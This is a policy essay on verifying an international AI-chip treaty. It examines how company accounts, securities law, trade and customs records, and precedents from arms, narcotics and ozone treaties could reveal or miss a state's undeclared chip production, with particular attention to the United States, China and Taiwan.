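Outsiders have less information about Huawei, which has no publicly traded shares and so owes no accounts to outside shareholders. SMIC's shares trade in Hong Kong and Shanghai, but Beijing has authority over both markets. Epoch AI can estimate how many chips each American hyperscaler owns, but it can only assign Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers as a group. China can therefore learn more about American chips from company accounts than the United States can learn about Chinese ones.

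A supplier's accounts can also be accurate when a country's treaty declaration is false. Suppose the US government secretly bought 100,000 American-made chips from Nvidia at $40,000 each. Nvidia could include the $4 billion in its American data center revenue, where it would make up about 5 percent of the company's total revenue for the April quarter. The accounts would be accurate, so shareholders would have no grounds for complaint. The false figure would be in the treaty declaration, which Nvidia's auditors don't sign.

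### What US law lets the government keep secret

The government might also be able to change what a company records or publishes. The US provision that looks most relevant is section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 (reprinted in the Federal Reserve's *Periodical and Other Reports*), but it is narrower than it may appear. Section 13(a) requires listed companies to file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Section 13(b)(2) also requires them to keep accurate books "in reasonable detail" and to maintain internal controls. At reasonable intervals, they must compare the assets on their books with the assets they actually have, which for a chipmaker includes checking its stock of chips.

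Section 13(b)(3) lifts these bookkeeping and control duties for anyone who cooperates with a federal agency on a national security matter. The head of the agency must first issue a specific written directive under presidential authority and set out the facts that call for it. The directive expires after a year unless the agency renews it in writing. Every October the agency must send the House and Senate intelligence committees a summary of the directives in force during the previous year.

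A company with such a directive must still file its reports under section 13(a). Another paragraph forbids anyone to knowingly falsify the company's books, and on a literal reading a directive does not lift that ban. The company could apparently keep a secret stock of chips off its ordinary books, but section 13(b)(3) does not allow it to publish false accounts.

An early draft was more generous in one respect. The SEC Historical Society's *Proposed Amendatory Language (S. 305)* (1977) gives the drafters' reasons. They worried that a company doing secret defense work might break the law by withholding details from its accountants or by making entries in its books to protect the secret, and their exemption would have covered both. They added that the SEC should still be able to investigate misuse, to keep companies from using the exemption to hide illegal activities. That safeguard would do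 little to reassure a foreign government, since the SEC is part of the government it suspects.

A different rule does keep information out of company reports. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy* bars classified information from any report to the SEC, whatever other rules require. The company must show the material to the responsible agency before filing. In place of the missing information, the SEC receives a statement from the agency that the information is classified or that a decision is pending. The rule dates from 1968 and was still in the Code in July 2026.

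If the government classified a purchase of chips, the company would have to omit it from its reports. The agency's statement might alert a careful reader if the SEC made it public, but it would be very unlikely to include the number of chips. The government might not need the rule, because Nvidia can report its revenue without saying how many chips it sold or naming the buyers.

Nobody outside the government seems to know how often agencies have used section 13(b)(3). President George W. Bush assigned the president's role in it to the Director of National Intelligence in the White House's *Assignment of Function Relating to Granting of Authority* (2006). The White House refused to explain why or to say whether any president had ever used the power, according to a *BusinessWeek* story quoted in Talking Biz News' *SEC filings may not be as good in disclosure* (2006). Talking Biz News also said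 that companies could now omit national security matters from their SEC filings, which seems to confuse the bookkeeping exemption with the older rule on classified information.

Other countries that make chips have their own securities laws, and a government that wanted to hide chips could try to change those laws.

### Whether so many people could stay silent

Even if its securities law allowed the secrecy, State B would find it hard to hide 100,000 chips a year. It would need the cooperation of a chip designer, a fab, a packaging plant, a server assembler and whoever builds and powers the data centers. Thousands of employees would handle some part of the work. If the state had a free press and independent courts, it would run a serious risk of exposure, because an employee might talk to a journalist or a lawsuit might force a company to produce its records.

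Shareholders sometimes sue over where chips have gone. In two cases filed in September 2019, they accuse Nvidia's officers and directors of misleading investors about unsold stock at resellers and about how much cryptocurrency mining affected demand for its GPUs. Both cases were still pending in 2026. Shareholders usually sue because they think they have lost money, so they would have no such reason to sue if a government secretly bought chips at full price.

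Fewer people may also have to keep the secret than handle the chips. If State B gave its production figure only to the treaty body, workers could see 600,000 chips leave the factory without knowing that the official figure was 500,000. Perhaps only some officials and a few managers would know both numbers. A treaty could make the secret harder to keep by requiring states to publish each factory's output, so that employees could compare the figure with what they had seen. Chipmakers would probably object, because competitors could see the figures too.

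Many companies already keep secrets for the US government. *The Corporate Governance of National Security* (Verstein 2018) describes some 400 companies that do secret work and have foreign investors or clients who might influence them. They include the US operations of Rolls-Royce, BAE and Siemens. The government requires these companies to put people such as former spies and military officers on their boards, and these directors place security ahead of the shareholders' interests. The government refuses to release the full list, and the companies' public filings give very few details. These companies carry out only about 5 percent of classified government projects, so secret corporate work as a whole must be far more extensive.

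Hiding chips would differ from the secret work Verstein studied. The existence of the board program is public, and he learned a good deal about it from interviews with directors, lawyers and officials. The companies also don't have to contradict a declaration to other states. His findings show that large companies can do secret work for years without investors learning much about it, but not that a state could hide a sixth of its chip production.

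The smuggling cases suggest how much outsiders might miss. Epoch AI assumes that most of the smuggling goes undetected, even though US prosecutors want to find the chips. If the prosecutors' own government were hiding the chips, reporters would not have the indictments that revealed some of the largest diversions.

The risk of exposure also varies by country. An American official who hid chips would have to worry about newspapers and congressional committees. A Chinese official would have less to fear from domestic journalists, who are censored, or from courts, which the Communist Party controls. The United States would be unlikely to accept the Chinese press's silence as evidence that China had declared all its chips. China would have to trust American reporters to find chips that the US government had classified.

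## How earlier treaties dealt with states that make the controlled goods

If a chip treaty relied on supplier reports, other states could check Norway's chips fairly well but could hardly check the chips that China makes for itself. Importers complained about similar rules for other goods a century ago, and negotiators have since tried several ways to get producers to report too.

### The arms traffic conference of 1925

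In May 1925 the League of Nations brought delegations from 44 states to Geneva to negotiate a treaty on the international arms trade. Their draft required governments to license arms exports and publish figures for the trade. Viscount Cecil, a British minister who had worked on it, told the House of Lords that its main purpose was publicity (Hansard, 1925). Governments could still buy weapons wherever they liked, but other countries would know about it.

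The draft did not cover weapons that a government made for its own forces, and Greece objected on behalf of small countries that bought theirs abroad. Its delegate's speech is in the British India Office's *File 1355/1917 Pt 6 'Arms Traffic Convention'* (1925). He said that small countries would have to reveal their defense secrets while the great producing powers could keep "the most absolute secrecy". He predicted that small countries would build their own arms factories to avoid this disclosure, so a treaty meant to help restrain armaments would increase them.

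Few countries could escape a chip treaty by making their own chips. Making leading AI chips requires Dutch lithography machines, a supply of high-bandwidth memory and years of practice, and most importers have no realistic prospect of getting all three. But some large or rich importers already want chip factories for other reasons, and a treaty that ignored domestic production would give them another reason to build them.

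Sweden's delegate accepted the principle of publicity but agreed that it would affect countries unequally. He pointed out that it would also affect producers differently, because a country whose arms factories depended on foreign customers would reveal much of their output through its export figures, while one with a large home market would reveal much less. The same would be true of chips. Taiwan and South Korea export most of the AI chips and memory they make, so their customers' reports would cover most of their output. The United States and China have enough data centers to absorb nearly everything their factories can produce.

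Romania was worried that small countries on Russia's border would have to publish their arms purchases while Russia, which had declined to attend the conference, would not. A Romanian delegate conveyed his government's "serious concern" to Lord Onslow, the chief British delegate, who reported it in a telegram of May 8 that is also in the India Office file. Greece had by then proposed a resolution making equal treatment of producers and non-producers the basis of the treaty. According to the telegram, Onslow opposed discussing the resolution at once because many delegates had no instructions. Most of his colleagues agreed, and the conference president promised to try to persuade the Greeks to postpone it.

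The United States delegate, Theodore Burton, then said that his government would join a convention compelling producers to publish statistics of their arms production, an offer that might have settled the matter. Cecil promised that Britain would consider the idea sympathetically but noted that the draft for the moment dealt only with trade. The Japanese delegate described private manufacture as outside the conference's competence and, according to his speech in the India Office file, said this was already agreed.

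The final treaty therefore covered only trade and left manufacture for governments to take up later. It required each government to publish its arms imports and exports within two months of the end of every quarter, giving the value, the weight or number, and the country of origin or destination (League of Nations 1925, *Conference for the Supervision of the International Trade in Arms*). Article 6 described these returns as "a preliminary to a general system of publicity for armaments irrespective of their origin".

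Britain had wanted to leave warships out of the licensing system altogether. The government argued that nobody could hide the building or sale of a warship, so reports would add nothing. Chips, by contrast, are very easy to hide, because a single warehouse could hold the 100,000 that State B kept back.

The conference had the same argument over poison gas. The United States proposed a ban on exporting it, and Zanders (2025) describes in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* how the proposal failed. Burton himself had warned that the ban would stop other countries from acquiring gas while the producers kept theirs. General de Marinis of Italy said that countries that made gas would gain a disproportionate advantage unless every state gave up chemical warfare. Delegates also found no way to distinguish gases meant for war from the same chemicals used in ordinary industry. They dropped the export ban and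 instead wrote the Geneva Protocol, which forbids using chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but not making or possessing them.

A ban on use applies equally to producers and importers. The limits on training runs in the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues are similar. But an army usually knows when someone has attacked it with gas, while outsiders may never learn what a data center is training, so the parties to an AI treaty would still need to know where the chips are.

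The Geneva Protocol took effect, but the arms trade treaty never did. As of December 1929, Britain knew of only two arms producers that had ratified it, France and the Netherlands (Hansard, 1929). Hansard lists nine ratifications by May 1930, including Britain's. Britain had made its own ratification conditional on nine other countries ratifying too, including Germany, Japan and the United States. Poland, another of Russia's neighbors, ratified but suspended Article 6, presumably for the reason Romania had given. Leaving production out had made the treaty easier to write, but it gave importers a reason not to join.

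### Plans to report arms production, 1926 to 1934

The League took up manufacture separately. In December 1926 its Council appointed a commission to draft a convention on private arms makers, but in 1928 the members still could not agree on a single text, according to Hansard (1928). Their 1929 draft, which also never took effect, would have had governments license private arms makers and publish information about their output, but the treatment of government factories remained in dispute. The British foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, told Parliament that states would find it difficult to accept the draft before they had agreed on general disarmament, according to Hansard (1930).

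In July 1934 a French delegate named Aubert told a committee of the League of Nations' disarmament conference that both texts had failed because neither had reduced the inequality between producing and non-producing countries, or between private and government factories. The League's *Note by the President of the Conference* (1934) contains the minutes. The committee had just finished a much stricter set of draft articles, based largely on an American proposal.

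Each government would have to license its arms makers, list its own arms factories, and send copies of the licenses to a Permanent Disarmament Commission in Geneva. It would also have to report every order soon after a factory received it, send import and export licenses before the goods moved, and file an annual statement of everything made, imported and exported. The commission would publish all of this. Private and government factories would follow the same rules.

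Under these articles, State B would have had to declare its chip production, but it could still have reported 500,000 chips instead of 600,000. The committee's remedy was "permanent and automatic" inspection. Aubert said that international supervision would make producing and non-producing countries equally visible, and he wanted inspectors to see the warehouse records of materials coming in and finished weapons going out. He also thought that goods with both civilian and military uses would need the strictest supervision, with inspectors permanently on site. That group included aircraft and chemicals, and it would also include AI chips.

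Companies would have had reason to resist. The articles exempted manufacturing processes, trade secrets and companies' financial management from inspection, but the Swiss delegate still feared that reports of orders would help commercial spies. Nvidia, which does not name its three largest direct customers even to shareholders, might well make the same complaint about a chip treaty.

Persia's delegate, who represented an importing country, was glad that the committee had settled the question of equal treatment. Japan's delegate promised only to forward the results to his government. The disarmament conference later broke down without adopting a treaty, so nobody found out whether the large producers would have admitted the inspectors. The United States passed its own arms controls and told the League of Nations that they would let it comply with practically all of the 1925 convention, although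 such laws bind companies and not the government that enforces them.

### The UN arms register

When the UN General Assembly debated its arms register in 1991, many developing countries objected for much the same reason Greece had. They imported most of their major weapons, so a register of trade would list nearly everything they acquired, while the largest military powers could make their own without reporting them.

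In its compromise, Resolution 46/36 L, the Assembly asked states only for trade reports but invited them to add background information on the weapons they held and those they had bought from domestic factories. Only a minority of reporting states have done so.

The resolution left open the possibility of a fuller register, but the groups of government experts that met in 1994, 1997, 2000 and 2003 could not agree to treat holdings and domestic production the same way as trade. The 2003 group did agree to add shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles and smaller artillery to the register. Governments were evidently more willing to report trade in additional weapons than to report what they made for themselves. Egypt and other Arab states gave the register's narrow scope as a reason for not taking part, so the failure to include holdings and production on equal terms probably reduced the number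 of trade reports as well.

Even complete production figures would have been hard to check, because nobody else reports a tank that a state makes and keeps. The figures would still have had some value, since a defector or a leaked document could later contradict them. A chip treaty should make production reports compulsory but not count them as verification.

### Drug factories after 1931

Governments agreed to much stricter rules for narcotic drugs. Under a convention signed in July 1931, each manufacturer had to tell its own government every quarter how much of each drug it had received, made and used, and how much remained in stock. The government also had to supervise the raw materials in each factory.

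These figures help officials check a manufacturer because they constrain each other. A factory that uses 1,000 kilograms of opium containing 10 percent morphine should be able to extract nearly 100 kilograms of morphine. If it reports only 60, officials have good reason to look for the rest.

The convention also capped production. Each government estimated how much of every drug its country would need for medicine and science in the coming year. A four-member Supervisory Body examined the estimates and wrote its own for any country that sent none, even if that country had not joined the convention. By November 1 the body issued a statement of each country's needs, and the total set the limit for legal manufacture worldwide. A producing country could make only enough for its own needs, its reserves and the orders it received from abroad. If it made too much, it had to subtract the surplus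 from the next year's production.

Another body, the Permanent Central Board, received trade figures every quarter and figures for manufacture, consumption and stocks every year. It compared them with the estimates and could demand an explanation from a government that seemed to have exceeded its limits. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the board could alert the other governments and the League's Council.

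In November 1932 Spain's representative on the League of Nations Council asked whether arms negotiators could learn from the system for controlling narcotics. The League's staff replied in *Analogies between the Problem of the Traffic in Narcotic Drugs* (1933). They thought that, politics aside, an arms treaty could copy nearly all of the system's reporting rules. They expected more reliable results for arms, because weapons are bulkier than drugs and harder to make in secret.

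Chips resemble drugs more than artillery in some of the ways that concerned the League's staff. Like drugs, they are small for their value and easy to smuggle. But the staff noted that limits on drugs were easier to apply because specialized firms made them and had formed cartels, which could divide a quota among their members. The arms industry was less concentrated. Chipmakers have no such cartel, but TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips and three companies make nearly all of their memory, so a treaty body would have few manufacturers to follow.

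The staff also thought that an arms treaty could ignore raw materials, since arms factories used basic metals and chemicals that would be impractical to track. AI chips contain more distinctive parts. If a chip factory had to report the memory stacks it received, as drug makers reported their materials, inspectors could compare the number of stacks with the number of chips the factory claimed to have made.

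The cap would be harder to copy. Doctors can estimate how much morphine their patients need, but there is no similar limit on how many AI chips a country can use. A company that doubles its stock can usually use the new chips. States would have to bargain over the cap, and each would have a reason to ask for more chips.

The League of Nations memorandum identified a more serious difference between drugs and arms in who was likely to cheat. A drug maker might sell to smugglers without its government's knowledge, so the drug convention relied on governments to license reputable firms and supervise them. An arms maker could presumably produce illegal weapons only with the "connivance of the State". International control of governments therefore mattered more for arms than for drugs, and governments' control of their own companies mattered less.

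The drug convention was weakest against governments. Manufacturers sent their quarterly reports to their own officials, and the Supervisory Body could amend a government's estimate only with that government's consent. In the late 1930s the American delegate to the League's opium committee accused Japan of tolerating heroin manufacture in parts of China under its control. Quarterly reports were little use against factories that the responsible government did not want to find. They were better suited to the ordinary problem of licensed firms diverting drugs, and governments kept the system of estimates and statistics in the 1961 drug convention, which is still in force. A chip treaty could use similar reports against a dishonest chipmaker, but not against State B's government.

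### The banned gas CFC-11

In one case, outsiders discovered that countries' production reports were incomplete. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires governments to report how much of each ozone-damaging chemical they make, import and export. One of these chemicals is CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam. The treaty required developing countries, the last legal producers, to stop making it for most uses by 2010. According to countries' reports, world production had been close to zero since 2006.

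The gas stays in the air for about 50 years on average, and scientists can calculate emissions from its concentration:

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

Suppose 100,000 tonnes of CFC-11 break down in a year, but the total in the air falls by only 50,000. New emissions must have added the other 50,000. Some of these are legitimate, because old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11 for decades, but these leaks should gradually decline.

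Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the concentration of CFC-11 at remote sites around the world fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then only about half as fast. A simple model of the atmosphere implied that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000 tonnes, or 25 percent. More detailed models suggested that changes in air circulation might account for up to half of this increase. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north. The researchers concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

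*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise in emissions to eastern China. The study combined models of the wind with frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the concentration jumps when polluted air arrives from the mainland, to estimate which regions had released the gas. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, give or take 3,000, and most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The source of the rest of the global rise was less certain because the stations could not detect emissions from every part of the world.

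Neither study could show who had made the gas or whether any official had known. But investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a nonprofit, had already found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11, and the Chinese government increased its inspections. Later measurements showed that global emissions fell sharply between 2018 and 2019. The treaty's reports had not revealed the illegal production, but they contained a declared figure that scientists could show was wrong.

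Outsiders could measure the stock of CFC-11 in the air without relying on the producer, but they have no such measurement of State B's stock of chips. South Korea and Japan did not need China's permission to sample air on their own islands. Nothing similar escapes from a finished AI chip. Chip factories do release fluorinated gases that they use for etching and cleaning, but factories for phone processors and ordinary memory use the same gases, and equipment at the plant can destroy most of them. Nobody could work out from these gases how many AI chips a factory had made. Installed chips draw power and give off heat, but the heat soon disperses, whereas CFC-11 from several years of secret production was still in the air when scientists looked for it.

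The total ban on CFC-11 also made the evidence easier to interpret, because new production on that scale was a violation whatever its exact size. A treaty that allowed State B to make 500,000 chips would require measurements precise enough to distinguish 500,000 from 600,000.

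## Which producer states other countries' trade records can still check

State B designed, made and kept its chips at home, so nobody abroad had a record of them. Most real producers leave more records abroad. The supply chain for Nvidia's chips runs through the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, so a chip and its parts cross several borders before the chip is used, and two governments could report each crossing. A treaty body could learn more from these reports about some states than about others.

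| State | Goods that cross its border | Who else could report them | What foreign records would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Finished chips and servers come in; processor dies from Arizona go out | Taiwan, plus Mexico and other countries that assemble servers | Chips both made and packaged in the United States |
| Taiwan | Memory and machines come in; chips and servers go out | South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan; every country that buys the chips | Chips installed in Taiwan, unless a foreign company designed them |
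| South Korea | Memory goes out; finished chips come in | Taiwan, for both | Chips that Korean companies design, make and use at home |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines go out; finished chips come in | Countries that buy the machines; Taiwan and server exporters | Very little |
| Japan | Materials, machines and some memory go out; finished chips come in | Countries that buy the goods; Taiwan and server exporters | Little so far |
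| China | Machines and some Nvidia chips come in; few AI chips go out | The Netherlands, Japan and the United States; South Korea for memory | Most chips that Huawei and other Chinese companies design |

### American chips from Taiwan

The United States has more AI chips than any other country, and it imports nearly all of them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components explorer*, TSMC has most of the world's capacity for the two generations of manufacturing process that leading AI chips use and controls essentially all CoWoS packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale or yield. TSMC does this work in Taiwan, so almost every leading American chip has passed through the island.

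If a treaty counted a chip as made when it is packaged, American production would be close to zero. The treaty body could then check the American stock the same way as State A's, with Taiwan as the main supplier. Taiwan's past export records would also cover much of the opening stock.

Many of the chips reach the United States through Mexico, where contract manufacturers put them into servers, and Taiwan's records then list Mexico as the destination. Suppose the United States declares that it imported 4 million chips in a year. Taiwan reports sending 2.5 million directly to the United States and 2 million to Mexico. Mexico reports that it kept 100,000 of these and sent the other 1.9 million to the United States inside servers. The foreign figures add up to 4.4 million, so the United States has to explain a gap of 400,000 chips. Without Mexico's report, the treaty body would not know how many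 of the 2 million chips sent to Mexico went on to the United States. More of the chips may soon travel directly, because Foxconn and another Taiwanese manufacturer, Wistron, have set up server assembly in Texas.

Taiwan's records would be particularly useful for chips that companies design for themselves, such as Google's TPUs. These chips don't appear in Nvidia's accounts, but Google still has to import them. Epoch AI notes that Google and Amazon leave their stocks of finished chips with manufacturing partners, so the treaty body would also need those partners' warehouse records.

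A few American AI chips have been made entirely outside Taiwan. GlobalFoundries made the first chips for Groq, a US company, in New York State, and those chips don't use high-bandwidth memory. Intel has advanced factories in Arizona and packaging plants in New Mexico, and the US government has owned about a tenth of the company since August 2025. Neither Groq nor Intel has had much of the AI chip market, but if the US government wanted AI chips that no foreign government could count, Intel would be an obvious supplier.

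### What changes when production moves to Arizona

TSMC's first factory in Arizona is increasing its output and already contributes to the company's profits (Chen 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). By July 2026 it had made some of the first processors for Nvidia's GB300, according to Taiwan's *Commercial Times* (cited in Saleem 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs*). But TSMC still had to send them to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging.

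So far, the Arizona factory has made American chips easier to track. The processors go from the United States to Taiwan for packaging and return as finished chips, and both governments can report each shipment. Taiwan's government would stop recording them only if packaging also moved out of Taiwan.

TSMC plans to do that. Its $265 billion investment program in the United States includes two advanced packaging plants in Arizona, Saleem reports. Once those plants are running, TSMC could take Nvidia's current chips from blank wafer to finished package in the United States. In June 2026, TSMC also signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor, an American packaging company, to expand advanced packaging and testing in the country, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). Amkor began building its own Arizona plant in October 2025 and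 expected at the time to start production there in early 2028.

The wafer factories are further along. According to Zhang Yaqi's *台积电法说会*, a report on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, the second Arizona factory is complete, TSMC is installing its machines, and the company has moved the start of production up to the third quarter of 2027. Chen expects machines to arrive at a third factory in September 2027, and workers are preparing the site for a fourth. TSMC is also considering Texas. But it plans 13 new factories and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and only five or six abroad, so Taiwan will probably remain the main source of American chips for some time.

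Even a modest shift of packaging to the United States would matter. Suppose American data centers install 5 million new chips a year and plants in Arizona package 1 million of them. Foreign records would still cover the other 80 percent, but the United States could hide 100,000 chips, as many as State B did, by understating Arizona's output by a tenth.

The treaty body would have some other foreign evidence. Under the June agreement, TSMC buys packaging and testing services from Amkor, as Evertiq's *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US* (2026) describes. TSMC should therefore know how many chips it has paid Amkor to package, and Taiwan's government could ask the company's headquarters for the number. This is weaker evidence than a customs record, because the plants would be under American law and Washington could try to stop them from sharing the figures. The evidence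 also depends on TSMC being involved. On the October call, its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that TSMC was discussing a partnership with Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, but would have to operate any plant itself. If Musk's engineers ran the factory instead, nobody in Taiwan would need to know what it made.

South Korea could also take over part of Taiwan's role. Korean memory that now goes to Taiwan for packaging would go to Arizona, and South Korea could report how much it sent. That figure could support a rough estimate of the number of chips. This evidence may not last either, since Micron is building memory factories in Idaho.

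### Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan

Taiwan would find it hard to keep many AI chips secretly, because its customers can report most of its output and most of the remaining chips have a foreign designer with its own records. For Nvidia's chips, the treaty body would have to get those records from the United States, so it could check American and Taiwanese reports against each other. This check would not cover chips that a Taiwanese company designed for use in Taiwan.

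Most of South Korea's AI chips come from abroad. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the South Korean government and several of the country's largest companies. Taiwan could report those chips as exports, and Nvidia would have its own sales records.

But South Korea is closer to self-sufficiency than its role as a memory supplier suggests. Rebellions, a Korean company, designs AI chips that Samsung can manufacture, package and supply with memory. If Korean data centers buy them, no finished chip has to cross a border. Rebellions is tiny compared with Nvidia, so the gap in trade records is small for now. In principle, though, South Korea could pose the same kind of problem as China.

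The Netherlands would be as easy to check as Norway, because its data centers use imported chips. ASML's records are more useful for checking other countries. The company knows where it has delivered each machine, and its engineers often service the machines afterward. A treaty body could use those records to identify which states are able to make advanced chips.

Japan's position is similar. Its companies sell silicon wafers, chemicals and machines to chip factories around the world, and Micron makes memory in Hiroshima, but Japan imports most of its AI chips. That could change if Rapidus, a state-backed company in Hokkaido, succeeds in mass-producing advanced chips, which it planned to begin in 2027. Japanese companies already design some processors for AI, so Japan would then have more of the supply chain at home.

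### China

Foreign sellers should have records of the Nvidia and AMD chips in China, but not of most of Huawei's Ascend chips. They know more about the early Ascend chips. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of US sanctions, but an intermediary later ordered Ascend dies from TSMC and passed them to Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million dies this way. TSMC should know the exact number. The latest Ascend chips at the time used two dies each, so 2 million dies were enough for about a million chips.

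South Korean companies should have records of the memory, too. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2024, about 38 percent of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory went to something other than the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It considers this consistent with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before new US export controls took effect. The 38 percent also includes memory for other buyers, unused capacity and any errors in the estimate, so it is only a hint of how much China bought. The sellers' invoices would give a much better figure.

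Both kinds of record become less useful as China uses up what it bought. By late 2026 its supply chain was complete at some steps and uncertain at others:

- Huawei and several smaller Chinese companies design AI chips, though Chinese designers have long relied on American software.
- SMIC manufactures most of Huawei's processors in China. It does so with older lithography machines, many of them from ASML, because the Dutch government has never licensed the export of an extreme ultraviolet machine to China.
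- Chinese companies can package the chips.
- Memory is the least certain step. CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory for computers, has been trying to join the three established makers of high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei announced in September 2025 that Ascend chips due in 2026 would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design.

China is therefore nearly self-sufficient in making chips, but not in building and maintaining the factories. This matters for a treaty because foreign companies may know a good deal about the machines in SMIC's factories, but they have no reason to know how many AI processors SMIC made last year, especially as SMIC also makes phone processors for Huawei. If Chinese memory replaces the Korean stockpile, trade records will no longer show any major part of the AI processors.

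American export controls have probably sped this up. In *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势*, a commentary in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, Zhang Mengran (2026) cites an Associated Press investigation from June that found the controls were helping Chinese chipmakers grow and weakening Nvidia's position in China. A Chinese state newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but Epoch AI's figures on Huawei's lead over Nvidia in China are consistent with the claim. The controls may well have slowed China's AI companies, but they have also replaced chips that an American company could have reported with Chinese chips that nobody outside China is able to report.

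Trade records would therefore favor China in a treaty with the United States, as company accounts already do. American negotiators would probably not accept that for long unless they had another way to measure Chinese production.

### Whether allies would contradict the United States

Chinese negotiators would have their own objection, because nearly all the foreign reports on American chips would come from countries friendly to the United States. On November 15, 2026, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

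The signatories call protecting sensitive technologies "a shared endeavour" and say they "engage in this common cause as aligned partners", as quoted in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). They also promise stronger enforcement of national rules protecting these technologies and propose five working groups, including one on supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out that the declaration does not name China. But the *Financial Times* described the declaration's aim as protecting AI supply chains from Chinese influence, according to Zhang Mengran, and China's foreign ministry responded by criticizing closed and exclusive circles.

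None of this commits the signatories to falsifying a report, but one part could give them a reason to withhold it. The declaration covers ports, logistics systems and the digital platforms that coordinate them, and it treats unauthorized exposure of their data as a danger to the signatories. A treaty body would need shipping data, but South Korea, for example, might argue that it could not give detailed records to an organization with Chinese officials on its staff.

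The group is also looser than the language suggests. The declaration comes out of Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025. By June its members included the Netherlands, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), but the Dutch did not sign the November declaration. Neither did Taiwan, which has the most useful records on American chips. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, notes that critics have called the initiative non-binding and faulted it for leaving out Canada and Mexico. Mexico's absence may help verification, because China might find Mexican reports on servers a little easier to believe.

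Allies have kept American secrets before. For decades, Japan's government denied any secret understanding that let US ships bring nuclear weapons into its ports. In 2010, a panel appointed by Japan's foreign ministry concluded that the two governments did have a tacit agreement. If a treaty body had asked Japan about American weapons in 1975, it would have received a false answer.

But hiding chips would take more than one false answer. Taiwan would have to lower its export figures, and Mexico would have to leave out the same chips if any of them passed through its factories. If the number were large, South Korea might also have to adjust its memory figures. Even honest governments have struggled to produce matching figures for the UN arms register, and three or four governments would find it harder still to coordinate false ones secretly every quarter. Taiwan's government alone might be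 able to hide 100,000 chips on Washington's behalf, but probably not 2 million.

The treaty body could make collusion harder by asking for serial numbers, invoices and customs entries instead of national totals. In August the State Department invited bids to build a "Silicon Highway", a system that would compare cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to pick out suspicious shipments. It would start in Panama, with up to $50 million for the pilot and any later expansion. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had not been able to confirm that anyone had won the contract. Such a system could show a treaty body how to match records on a large scale, but China would be very unlikely to accept a US-funded system as a check on American imports.

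Alliances cause the opposite problem for reports about China. Dutch, Japanese and Korean officials would have little reason to understate their companies' sales to Chinese factories, so the United States would probably trust their reports, but China might suspect them of overstating those sales. Detailed records would help here too, since China could compare each claimed delivery with its own import records and dispute any it did not recognize.

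### Taiwan's role in a treaty

The state-by-state comparison depends heavily on Taiwan, whose disputed status makes it an awkward party to any agreement. Its position is unusual even in Pax Silica, where Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists it as a guest, along with the European Union, Canada and the OECD. The UN's trade database has no entry under Taiwan's name, so analysts look for its trade under "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified".

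Nuclear inspectors have worked around the problem since 1971. Taiwan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 1970 as the Republic of China, while it still held China's seat at the United Nations. The UN gave the seat to Beijing in October 1971, and in December the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recognized Beijing as the only government entitled to represent China. Inspections in Taiwan continued under agreements it had already made, including one with the IAEA and the United States. The IAEA describes its relations with the authorities in Taiwan as non-governmental and calls the island "Taiwan, China" in its annual safeguards findings. Beijing has tolerated this arrangement for more than fifty years.

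The inspections did not settle every doubt about Taiwan's nuclear program. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been a CIA informant, left for the United States. The US government then pressed Taiwan to shut down its research reactor. The United States was Taiwan's protector and the main supplier of its nuclear industry, so it had far more influence than the inspectors.

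American influence would be a drawback in a chip treaty. The United States wanted the IAEA's checks on Taiwan to work, but a chip treaty would use Taiwan's records largely to check the United States. If negotiators copied the three-way agreement exactly, the United States would be a party to the arrangement that supplied evidence about its own imports, and China could fairly object. The treaty body would do better to make an agreement directly with the authorities in Taiwan, in the same non-governmental form.

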